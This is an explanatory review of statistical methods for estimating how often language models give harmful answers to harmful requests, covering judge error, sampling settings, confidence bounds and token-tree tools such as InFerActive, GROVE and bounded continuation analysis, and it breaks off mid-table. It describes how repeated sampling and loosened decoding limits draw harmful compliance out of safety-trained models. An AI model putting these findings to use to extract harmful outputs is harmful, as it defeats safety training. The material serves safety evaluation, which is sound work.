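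Using one judge throughout doesn't fully solve this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different mistakes on each system, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. They also cite a real case in which judges often classified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, as harmful. The distortion can be greater when failures are rare. If two models each fail once in 10,000 answers, but the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 safe answers from the first and two in 1,000 from the second, the second will appear to fail almost twice as often.

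Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model. Beyer and colleagues suggest that people check about 100 answers whenever a study introduces a new attack or defence, which is enough to reveal gross errors but not a false-flag rate of one in 1,000. They also acknowledge that machine learning has progressed quickly in other areas despite flawed measurements, and a large enough difference between two models will be detectable despite the noise.

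### Why a rate holds only for its own settings

Huang and colleagues (2023) showed early on that sampling settings matter for safety. As Chouldechova and colleagues describe it, they drew eight answers to each harmful prompt under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the worst of the 392 answers, and the prompt counted as a failure if a judge found that answer harmful. On Llama 2 13B Chat, 89% of prompts failed. A leading attack of the time, which adds computer-optimised text to the prompt, caused 31% to fail.

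However, the optimised attack got only one answer per prompt. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 attempts, so the two percentages measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 answers to each prompt under every setting. The failure rate for single answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one failure in 49 answers rose with temperature.

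The two findings are consistent because higher temperatures spread failures over more prompts. For example, two prompts might fail 0% and 40% of the time at a low temperature, and 10% and 30% at a higher one. The average is 20% at both temperatures, but the first prompt never fails at the low one and has a 99% chance of failing at least once in 49 answers at the higher one. Much of Huang and colleagues' 89% therefore came from the number of attempts, but they were right to warn that a prompt that looks safe under one setting may fail under another.

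In later experiments, raising the temperature moved the average failure rate in different directions. Larsen tested each prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature 1. But full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that, for two reasoning models with extra safety training, the failure rate on a set of jailbreak prompts climbed sharply above a temperature of 0.8, while top-p and top-k had milder effects. The models and prompts in these experiments differ too much to support a general rule.

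A small change in sampling settings can greatly change the rate of a rare failure. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model opens with "Sorry" 9,999 times in 10,000 and with "Sure" once, and that it fails whenever it opens with "Sure" and never otherwise. Its failure rate is then one in 10,000. At temperature 0.6, the rate falls to about one in 4.6 million, and at 1.5 it rises to about one in 465. With top-p at 0.95, it is zero. Real answers involve a choice like this at every token, so no simple formula converts the rate under one setting into the rate under another.

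Some systems use decoding methods that the usual settings don't cover. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method that first checks whether the model's greedy answer begins as a refusal. If it does, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the system samples an answer at high temperature. In the example above, the user would always get a refusal, so a failure rate measured by plain sampling would not apply to a product that used this method.

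An evaluator testing a closed product should use the settings its customers get and repeat the test if the developer changes them. Open-weight models are harder to test because whoever runs the model chooses the settings. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) gives the recommended settings for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, as a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20. Tests run with the top-p and top-k limits miss failures that depend on unlikely tokens, and anyone who downloads the model can turn those limits off. The evaluator should therefore also measure the failure rate without the limits and report the two rates separately.

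## How many random samples a rare failure requires

Once the evaluator has fixed the judge and the settings, the number of answers determines how rare a failure plain sampling is likely to reveal. If a prompt's failure rate is p, one answer avoids failure with probability 1 − p. For n independent answers these probabilities multiply, so the whole batch avoids failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and

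chance of at least one failure in n answers = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails once in 10,000 answers on average, a random sample of 100 answers has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) of containing a failure. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 29,956 answers, the smallest n for which 0.9999ⁿ is at most 0.05.

| True failure rate | Chance of a failure in 100 answers | In 1,000 | In 10,000 | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
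|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | about 3 million |

Multiplying the number of samples n by the failure rate p gives the average number of failures. This is close to the chance of at least one failure only when the product is far below 1. Angell and colleagues overlook this in a footnote, where they put the chance of at least one failure a day at about 1, given a failure rate of one in a million and a million queries a day. The average is one failure a day, but the chance of at least one is 63%.

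The formula also requires independent answers. If a server returns a stored reply to a repeated prompt, a thousand recorded answers may come from a single draw. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe point out in *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) that answers that continue from the same sampled opening are also correlated, because they all depend on which opening the model produced.

### What a clean batch rules out

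Often the evaluator has the opposite problem. They have read n answers without finding a failure and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual approach is to find the rate at which a clean batch would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If n independent random samples contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound p on the failure rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. After 100 clean answers, the failure rate could still be about 3%, which would mean about 30,000 failures if users sent the prompt a million times. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

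The 95% describes the method's reliability, not the probability that the true failure rate is below 3%. If the true rate were above the limit, a batch with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The 3% is also not an estimate of the rate, because the limit for a batch with no failures depends only on the batch's size. A model that never fails and one that fails once in 1,000 answers get the same limit after 100 answers without a failure.

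Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators also want companies to use it when a side effect is first reported after a drug goes on sale, which can make the effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. For a language model, thoroughness depends largely on the judge. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the limit after a batch with no detected failures doubles to about 6/n.

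The limit also applies only to the group the evaluator sampled. With 1,000 clean answers, 100 in each of ten languages, the average failure rate across the languages could be as high as 0.3%, but the rate in any one language could be as high as 3%. If an evaluator calculates a separate 95% limit for each of 313 prompts, up to 16 of the limits could be too low on average. To be 95% confident that all 313 limits are correct, the evaluator can divide the 5% chance of error among them, which raises the limit for a prompt with no failures in n answers from 3/n to about 8.7/n.

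### Intervals for small counts

When a batch does contain failures, the evaluator can report a range with the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, often called the exact interval. Take 10 failures in 10,000 answers. The lower limit is the rate at which 10 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 10 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. This gives a range of about 4.8 to 18 in 10,000. (Angell and colleagues use the same example, but a slip in the exponent makes their printed upper limit ten times too small, below the estimate itself.)

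A common shortcut for a 95% confidence interval is to take the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but this works badly for rare failures. With one failure in 100 answers, it gives a range from −0.95% to 2.95%, whereas the exact interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. With no failures, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, which treats 100 clean answers as proof that the model never fails. The exact interval is conservative, meaning that it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

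Software usually computes a two-sided 95% confidence interval, which allows a 2.5% error on each side. For n samples with no failures, this gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n, rather than the one-sided limit of about 3/n. An evaluator who only needs an upper limit can request the one-sided version.

The relative precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures. With ten failures, the upper limit is nearly four times the lower limit. With a hundred, the limits are roughly 20% above and below the estimate. If the failure rate is one in 10,000, collecting a hundred failures takes about a million answers, compared with 30,000 for a good chance of seeing at least one.

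### From greedy answers to probabilities

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) introduced the first formal framework for judging a model by its output distribution. It proposed using such limits instead of judging one greedy answer. For each prompt, the evaluator draws a batch of answers, counts the failures and reports a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit on the probability that the next answer will be a failure.

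Their main application was *unlearning*, or training a model to forget particular material. They tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that the training had worked, but sampling produced correct answers to questions about the books, which showed that the greedy test was wrong. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10%, though the true rates may have been lower.

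They then compared greedy answers to harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with batches of 1,024 sampled answers. In all three small models they tested, the sampled answers were more harmful on average. If a batch had contained no harmful answers, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would have been 0.29%, so a batch this size can rule out common failures but not a rate of one in 10,000.

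Scholten and colleagues also provide a limit for graded scores, such as the share of a secret that an answer reveals. The limit is the observed share of answers above a cut-off score plus a margin of √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2n), where n is the number of answers and α is the accepted chance of error. With 1,024 answers and α at 5%, the margin is 3.8%, so the limit is at least 3.8% even if no answer scores above the cut-off. The margin is large because the limit holds for every possible cut-off at once. Reducing the margin to 0.29% would take about 175,000 answers. For rare failures, the evaluator should therefore choose one cut-off in advance and count the answers above it.

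### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues drew about ten times as many answers per prompt. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, another public test set, including the request for a fraudulent email, and gave them without jailbreaks to five open-weight models with safety training. Each model gave one greedy answer and 10,000 sampled answers at temperature 1 to each request, for a total of more than 15 million sampled answers. A small judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

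| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B failed on five of the 313 requests. With 10,000 attempts at each, it failed at least once on nearly three-quarters of them. The number of failed requests rose sixfold for the weakest model, which had little room to get worse, and about sixtyfold for Olmo.

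The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen at first, but on more after about 1,000 answers per request. Llama also looked safer in a separate test with only 100 answers per request, producing a harmful answer to 11% of the 100 requests tested, compared with 17% for Qwen.

The share of requests that fail at least once is not a sound basis for choosing between models, because it is not a failure rate. Suppose model A fails once in 100 answers on 20% of requests, model B fails once in 2,000 answers on 80% of requests, and neither fails on the rest. With 100 answers per request, about 13% of A's requests and 4% of B's will show a failure. With 10,000, the shares rise to about 20% and 80%. B now looks four times worse, but A causes five times as many failures if users send all the requests equally often.

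Llama's 74.0% could mean that it fails on every request about once in 7,400 answers. It could also mean that it fails far more often on most requests and never on the rest, although the 11% found with 100 answers makes that unlikely. To estimate how much harm a model would do, an evaluator needs to count the failures for each request, not just record whether there was one. The share of requests with at least one failure is more relevant to a persistent attacker, who can keep asking and needs only one harmful answer.

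Counting requests this way also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would make 63% of the requests that got only safe answers appear to fail at least once. But the same judge found no harmful answer to 82% of the requests put to Olmo, so false flags can't explain most of Llama's result unless they were much more common on Llama's answers.

A request that produced no failures in 10,000 attempts may still have a failure rate of up to about three in 10,000, by the rule of three. All five models are small by current standards and answered without a separate reasoning stage, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to today's leading models. The experiment still shows that safety training can make failures rare without eliminating them, and that testing one answer per request can miss nearly all of the affected requests.

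### Starting from a prior

An exact interval doesn't state how probable any particular failure rate is. Bayesian methods do, but the evaluator has to begin with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses which rates seemed plausible before the test. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. After r failures in n answers, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is

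Beta(a + r, b + n − r)

The calculation adds the number of failures to a and the number of other answers to b. If a and b both start at 1, every failure rate is equally plausible before sampling. After 100 answers with no failures, the posterior is Beta(1, 101), which gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 2.9%. The rule of three gives almost the same bound, but here the 95% is a probability about the failure rate itself, provided one accepts the prior.

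For rare failures, the prior can matter more than the data. An evaluator who started with Beta(1, 9999), which has a mean of one in 10,000, would get a limit of 0.03% after the same 100 answers. That limit would come almost entirely from the prior, because it was already 0.03% before the test. Anyone reporting a Bayesian limit should state the prior and show how the limit changes under a less optimistic one.

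The main advantage of computing a posterior for each prompt is that the posteriors can be combined to answer questions about a whole test set. Kher and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. Under greedy decoding it refused 98 of them, but only about 94 had a refusal probability above 95%. They also estimated a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the prompts less than 2% of the time, which a single run could not have shown.

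Exact intervals assume that the evaluator fixed the number of answers in advance. With a posterior, the evaluator can update after each answer and use the result to choose the next prompt. Kher and colleagues tried a method that picks the prompt whose next answer should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts pass a threshold. On two tests of AI agents, it needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than sampling every prompt equally. On the refusal test, it needed just as many runs with a 95% threshold, because nearly all the prompts behaved alike and each needed many answers to confirm that it passed. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54% to 84% fewer runs.

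A safety evaluator looking for rare failures would need a much stricter threshold than 95%. Starting from the flat prior, it takes about 30,000 answers without a failure to be 95% sure that a prompt's failure rate is below one in 10,000, so the Bayesian approach needs about as many samples as plain sampling.

### More prompts or more answers to each

With a fixed budget, drawing more answers to each prompt means testing fewer prompts. The best split depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate the average failure rate across all prompts users might send or the failure rate of particular prompts.

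For the average, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe derive the variance of the estimate when the evaluator draws N answers in total, n to each prompt:

variance = (n × V_between + V_within) ÷ N

V_between is the variance of the rates across prompts, and V_within is the average variance of single answers to the same prompt. When N is fixed, the variance rises with n, so one answer per prompt is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same result for a different measurement, provided extra prompts are freely available.

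If prompts are expensive to write or check, several answers to each can be better. The best number is then

n = √((cost per prompt ÷ cost per answer) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

where ρ is V_between divided by the sum of the two variances. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured how consistently Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gave the same answers to competition mathematics problems, and found a ρ of 0.48. At that value, 100 answers to one problem are worth only about two answers to different problems for estimating the average. If a new prompt cost 100 times as much as an answer, the formula would recommend about ten answers per prompt.

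Rare failures can give a very different ρ. Suppose half the prompts produce a failure in 2 of every 10,000 answers and the rest never do. Then ρ is about 0.0001, and the formula gives about 1,000 answers per prompt at the same costs. But if one prompt in 10,000 always fails and the others never do, the average failure rate is the same but ρ is 1, so the evaluator should sample one answer per prompt. Since the evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which case applies, spending the whole budget on a few prompts is risky.

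The table shows what 30,000 answers with no failures would establish at 95% confidence if the evaluator drew the prompts at random from those that users send. The last column allows for the worst case, in which some untested prompts always fail.

| Prompts × answers to each | Upper limit for any one tested prompt | Upper limit for the average across users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 × 1 | 95% | 0.01% |
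| 3,000 × 10 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 300 × 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 30 × 1,000 | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 × 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

Public test sets also contain a limited number of prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines this limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score. The recommended plan added questions first, then reworded the prompt once all 200 questions were in use. A plan that only added questions could not improve beyond that point.

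StrongREJECT has only 313 requests, but showing that a model's failure rate is at most one in 10,000 on each request separately would take about 9.4 million answers from that model, even if none of them was a failure.

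## Exploring the tree of continuations by hand

Plain sampling is inefficient partly because most answers repeat what the evaluator has already read. An evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities can instead inspect the branches of the token tree directly. If one branch holds 60% of the probability and every continuation below it is a refusal, the evaluator can label that branch once instead of reading about 600 versions of the same refusal in a batch of 1,000 random answers.

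### Earlier tree interfaces

According to Hwangbo and colleagues, researchers first drew trees of possible outputs for machine translation and related models. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes the interface behind Loom, a later tool that uses a tree for writing fiction. A writer gives GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the opening of a story and requests several continuations. The writer can then continue any of these in several ways, building a tree of passages. Five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages this way. The trees soon became too large to navigate by following the branches, so Reynolds and McDonell added search, bookmarks and chapters. The public version, socketteer's *loom*, also has a view that plots possible continuations as blocks, and clicking on a block zooms in on what could follow it.

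Reynolds and McDonell argue against branching at regular intervals, because at some points the model gives one token a probability above 99%, and forcing a different one produces incoherent text. Their *adaptive branching* samples distinct next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, so the tree splits mainly where the probability is spread across several tokens. This suits fiction writing, but a safety review that uses it could miss failures that begin with an improbable token.

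*generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) describes a tree tool for examining models as well as for writing. The tool displays the tree from *beam search*, an algorithm that extends only the k most probable partial answers at each step. The thickness of the line leading to each *node*, or point in the tree, indicates that node's probability. Six non-experts and four computational linguists tried the tool and found it easy to use, but one of the linguists pointed out that the display is misleading when many tokens are about equally likely. If fifty next words each have a probability of 2%, a tree showing only three of them leaves out 94% of the probability.

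Even a narrow tree can show a reviewer outputs they would miss by reading only the top answer. Using the same tool, Spinner, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Unwritten*, asked a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters whether human surveillance was good or bad. The most probable output was an apology and a refusal to answer, but other branches argued about the Chinese government. This was a single demonstration on one small model, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

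In May 2025, vgel published *logitloom*, which builds token trees in a web browser. The user sets the tree's depth in tokens, the number of options at each node, and a top-p limit on those options. Clicking on any node expands the tree from there. The program needs a service that returns token probabilities and accepts a *prefill*, the start of an answer that the user writes and the model continues. Its code lists OpenAI's service as offering only probabilities and Anthropic's as offering only prefill. Since outsiders can't get token probabilities from GPT-6 Astra, exploring a tree by hand is mainly an option for open-weight models and for developers testing their own.

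### Why a full token tree becomes unreadable

A tree ten tokens deep with only three options for each token has 59,049 paths and 88,572 nodes, and ten tokens may not complete a sentence. Hwangbo and colleagues drew an ordinary tree of a model's sampled output at three depths. The six-token tree had a few readable branches, but the nine-token tree was so tall that its text was barely legible.

Tokens are also poor units for reading. A model may produce "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", which an ordinary tree shows as three nodes. A token that was certain to come next takes up as much room as one that had a likely alternative. And a reader can't judge a node in isolation, because its meaning depends on every token before it.

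However, most of these nodes have almost no probability, and one likely branch may represent more of the model's behaviour than thousands of unlikely ones. Hwangbo and colleagues built the tool InFerActive to take advantage of this.

### How InFerActive works

The user chooses a model, a prompt and the sampling settings, and InFerActive generates an initial tree of the most probable answers. Hovering over a node shows the probability of its token and the node's *cumulative probability*, which is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. In one example, where a model has to count the letter r in "strawberry", a node with the token "3" has a cumulative probability of about 19.6%, so roughly one answer in five passes through it.

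A slider limits the display to the N most important branches. The program ranks nodes by cumulative probability, breaking ties by placing the node nearer the start of the answer first. From each of the top N nodes, it follows the most likely tokens to the end of the answer. With N set to 3, the screen shows three complete answers, but they may not be the three most probable ones, because the program selects the nodes first and then finds one answer for each.

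InFerActive merges consecutive tokens into one phrase wherever the path doesn't branch, either because only one continuation is possible, as with the pieces of "strawberry", or because the filter has hidden the alternatives. Stronger filtering therefore produces longer, more readable phrases. But a long phrase may look like something the model was certain to write even when the filter has hidden other options, so the evaluator should check the probabilities along it.

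The program generates the rest of the tree only as the user expands nodes at its edge. For each expansion, the program explores the possible tokens for three levels, then completes the text by choosing the most likely token at each step. The user can read complete answers but must expand the tree again to see alternatives beyond the third new token.

The user can mark any node as good or bad. The label applies to everything below that node and to any unbranched run of tokens leading up to it. If all the branches from a node have the same label, the node gets it too. A side panel lists the labelled branches and shows the total probability of the good ones, the bad ones and both together. The user can hide the good branches to look for patterns among the bad ones, or hide everything already labelled. Pinning a node removes everything except the part of the tree below it.

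### A review session

Suppose an evaluator asks an open-weight model to name the capital of Australia, sampling at temperature 1 without top-k or top-p, and counts any answer that contains a false statement as a failure. Suppose also that the model opens with "The capital of Australia is" 90% of the time, "Canberra" 7%, "Australia's capital is" 2% and something else 1%.

The evaluator starts with the most likely branch. They can't label it at "is", because the answer could still be right or wrong. The next token is "Canberra" with a probability of 98%, "Sydney" with 0.5% and something else with 1.5%. Labelling the branch good at "Canberra" covers 0.90 × 0.98, or 88.2% of the probability. The evaluator then labels the answers that start with "Canberra" as good, which adds 7%.

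Next, the evaluator expands the unlikely opening "Australia's capital is". The model continues it with "Canberra" 95% of the time and "Sydney" 5%, so both continuations need labels. After finding one wrong answer, the evaluator returns to the first branch, relaxes the filter and labels "Sydney" there too.

| Branch labelled | Probability | Label | Total good | Total bad | Still unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
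| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 88.2% | Good | 88.2% | 0% | 11.8% |
| Canberra | 7% | Good | 95.2% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Australia's capital is Canberra | 1.9% | Good | 97.1% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Australia's capital is Sydney | 0.1% | Bad | 97.1% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 0.45% | Bad | 97.1% | 0.55% | 2.35% |

If all five labels are right, the failure rate is between 0.55% and 2.9%. The upper limit assumes that every unexamined answer is a failure. With plain sampling, the evaluator would need about 100 answers without a failure to get the same upper limit, and it would hold only at 95% confidence.

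The method is much less efficient for rare failures. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, the evaluator would have to keep opening smaller and smaller branches until the unexamined share fell from 2.35% to below 0.01%.

The running total also depends on the sampling settings. With top-p at 0.95, an evaluator could label 100% of the tree without seeing any of the tokens that top-p removes.

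### How much time the tree saves

Hwangbo and colleagues first compared the tree with random sampling by simulation. They generated artificial trees up to 12 tokens deep, with top-k between 2 and 5 and top-p at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. For each tree, they counted how many random answers, and how many paths viewed by an evaluator, it took to cover a given share of the probability. Above 80% coverage, sampling took more than 20 times as many answers as the evaluator needed paths. For complete coverage, it took more than 80 times as many. Sampling takes longer because an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears only about once in 1,000 draws, while an evaluator using the tree can view it as a single path.

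However, an evaluator doesn't need to see every possible answer to estimate a failure rate. If a tenth of a model's answers are failures, 1,000 random answers will usually give an estimate within about two percentage points, even if many wordings never appear. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore overstate the problem in concluding that reliable evaluation is impossible with 1,000 samples. Even a complete tree can also leave out much of what the model could produce without sampling limits. With top-p at 0.9, each step can remove up to a tenth of the probability, so after 12 steps the tree might contain as little as 28% of the probability. Top-k could reduce it further.

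The researchers then tested InFerActive on 12 students with experience with language models. Each student also used a simpler version, which kept the tree and the filters but didn't merge tokens or use the more compact layout. The students had five minutes for each task, and the researchers limited the model's answers to two sentences.

In the first task, the students estimated how often a model would answer a simple reasoning question acceptably. One question was about a man whose only possible rescuer was a friend he had mocked, and the other was about two balls thrown in the air. Eleven of the 12 students finished in time with the full version, compared with seven using the simpler one. The median time was about 240 seconds with the full version and 285 with the simpler one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Estimates were significantly more accurate with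 the full version, though the median accuracy was above 97% with both.

The second task was closer to a safety review. The students looked for different kinds of unsafe answer from a chatbot for children, using prompts that asked for fictional dialogue about shoplifting or getting around parental controls. They typically found six or seven kinds with the full version and three or four with the simpler one, a statistically significant difference. They also found the full version easier to use and less mentally demanding, and liked its token-merging feature most.

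These results show that the display matters to someone already using a tree, but not that a tree is better than a spreadsheet. Hwangbo and colleagues didn't test that comparison, because they left random sampling out of the study on the grounds that their simulation had already shown it to be impractical. The trees in the safety task had only 151 and 138 complete answers, so a list of those answers with their probabilities would have been a fair alternative, and perhaps a strong one.

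Two researchers from the company that develops the Exaone models also tried InFerActive on their own model, in sessions of about 70 minutes. They normally relied on benchmarks, running each about 64 times to get a stable score, and found it inconvenient to check the outputs themselves. One of them asked the model for a random ten-digit number and was surprised that it favoured 8 as the first digit. When he asked for a number of a different length, the favoured first digit changed.

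The other researcher suggested publishing trees, rather than a few example answers, alongside benchmark results. People without access to the model could then check which branches an evaluator had examined and how the evaluator had labelled them. Both researchers were positive about the tool, but they had only a short guided trial. They also wanted more automation, such as a search function or a second model to check the answers.

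### Merging sampled answers into one graph

GROVE, the tool that Reif and colleagues designed after interviewing researchers, needs only finished answers, so it can work with closed models that don't reveal their token probabilities.

GROVE first splits each answer into words and links them in a chain. A small language model then scores how similar words from different answers are in meaning. If two words are similar enough and occur at similar positions, GROVE merges them into one node, unless this would create a loop. The user can adjust how similar the words must be. Finally, GROVE joins unbranched runs of words into phrases and draws each answer as a continuous line through the graph. Words that occur in more answers appear larger.

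Reif and colleagues also tried a tree of words, but a tree can't show answers rejoining after they diverge. If one answer opens with "Sorry" and another with "Unfortunately", and both continue with "I can't help with that", a tree repeats the shared ending on two branches. In GROVE, the two lines separate and then meet again. However, a reader might follow the start of one answer into the end of another and see an answer that doesn't exist. Drawing each answer as its own line lets the reader check whether a path is a real answer.

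When GROVE merges words, it could hide a difference that matters in a safety review. For very common words, it compares the neighbouring words instead of the words themselves. The words "can" and "cannot" have the same neighbours in "I can help" and "I cannot help", so GROVE could merge them if it treats both as common words. An evaluator should therefore label answers from the full text, which GROVE displays beside the graph.

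Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list in three online studies. Participants played the role of game designers, and the answers described fantasy monsters or places. Everyone used both displays, but the analysis excluded people who ran out of time on one of them.

| Task | Participants | Included in analysis | More accurate display | Average advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
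| Decide which of two sets of answers was more varied | 47 | 36 | Graph | 12 points | 3 to 21 |
| Answer questions about 20 answers to one prompt | 44 | 26 | List | 5.7 points | 1.5 to 9.8 |
| Find specific differences between 20 answers to one prompt and 20 to another | 40 | 40 | List | 10 points | 4 to 16 |

In the first study, both sets came from the same prompt at temperatures 0.1 apart, and the higher-temperature set counted as more varied. Participants strongly preferred the graph for this task. In the second, tasks included identifying the most common name and estimating how many answers mentioned something. The third included questions about which prompt had produced a particular sentence. Opinions were divided in both of these studies. The second study's result is less certain than the others because the analysis excluded 18 of the 44 participants, and people who ran out of time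 may have found one display harder to use.

None of the three studies asked people to look for harmful answers. Whether an answer is harmful depends on its details, so a list is probably better for judging that. Before reading individual answers, an evaluator could use the graph to see whether a new version of a model varies its answers more than the old one did.

The graph works best when answers are short and share much of their structure. When Reif and colleagues asked for stories about Seattle at temperature 1, the lines separated early and seldom met again, which made the graph unreadable. Adding more answers can tangle such a graph further. GROVE also shows only sampled answers, so it misses the same rare failures as a spreadsheet of those answers.

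### When a branch label is wrong

Labelling a branch saves time only if everything below it deserves the same label. In the session about Australia, the evaluator labelled "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as good before the answer ended. Suppose one in 50 of those answers went on to say, falsely, that Canberra is the country's largest city. The label would then hide failures in about 1.8% of all answers, more than three times the rate the evaluator found. The true failure rate could also exceed the supposed upper limit of 2.9%.

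The evaluator can check a branch by sampling complete answers that continue from it. About 150 answers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one with the mistake about Canberra's size. But to show that failures from this branch make up less than one in 10,000 of all answers, the evaluator would need about 26,000 samples from it without a failure. For a branch with most of the probability, checking the label takes nearly as many samples as testing the whole model.

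InFerActive labels a node as good when all its branches are good, which carries a similar risk. If the program counts only the branches it has generated so far, the label could also cover continuations that nobody has seen.

Filters make rare failures harder to find because they hide the least probable branches first. In the toy model from the first section, every answer that opens with "First" is a failure, but this is the least likely of the four openings. A display limited to the three most likely first tokens would leave it out. To find such failures, the evaluator has to loosen the filter and open branches based on what they might lead to, even if they are improbable. For example, when the request is harmful, an opening such as "Sure" is worth exploring however unlikely it is.

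Long answers are the hardest to explore. Hwangbo and colleagues acknowledge that InFerActive struggles with full trees for answers of several sentences. They argue that people can often judge quality from the first few sentences or even words. However, a model can start by refusing and comply later. Even if a model had only 1.2 effective options per token, an answer of 200 tokens would have about seven quadrillion effective paths. For such answers, an evaluator can use the tree to examine the first few tokens and find where refusals separate from compliance, then sample complete answers from each branch.

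## Adding up the probability of harmful branches

An evaluator who explores the tree by hand can calculate a range for the failure rate from the total probability of the branches they labelled bad and of those they left unexamined. A program can make the same calculation without a person opening each branch. It builds a *bounded token tree*, which keeps only the most likely tokens at each step and stops at a fixed depth. An automatic judge then labels the text at the end of each branch.

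Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb introduced the method in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025). They used a program called LLMChecker to measure properties such as gender bias and readability in short texts. In October 2026, Kapoor and colleagues adapted the method to harmful requests and called their version *bounded continuation analysis*.

### Building the tree

The evaluator first chooses three numbers: α, the share of the probability to keep at each step; k, the largest number of tokens to keep; and L, the depth of the tree in tokens. The program then follows these steps:

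1. Compute the model's probabilities for the first token and sort them.
2. Keep the likeliest tokens until they add up to at least α or there are k of them. Record the combined probability of all the other tokens as unknown.
3. Do the same after each token kept, until every branch has ended or is L tokens long.
4. Have the judge label the text at the end of each branch, known as a *leaf*.
5. Add up the probabilities of the harmful leaves to get the *harmful mass*, and add up everything discarded along the way to get the *unknown mass*.

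If the labels are right, the failure rate is at least the harmful mass, and at most the harmful mass plus the unknown mass.

Gross and colleagues use both α and k because each limits the size of the tree in a different situation. When the model is nearly certain, one token may reach α by itself, so the program skips the alternatives. The limit k keeps the tree from growing too fast when many tokens are plausible. On 153 test prompts, the three most likely tokens from Google's Gemma models accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average, but Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same share.

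### A worked example

Suppose α is 0.99 and k is 2. The model opens with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 8% of the time, and the program discards the remaining 2%. To keep the example short, assume the second token determines whether the answer is harmful.

| First token | What follows | Calculation | Probability | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Refusal | 0.90 × 0.98 | 0.882 | Safe |
| I | Compliance | 0.90 × 0.01 | 0.009 | Harmful |
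| I | Discarded tokens | 0.90 × 0.01 | 0.009 | Unknown |
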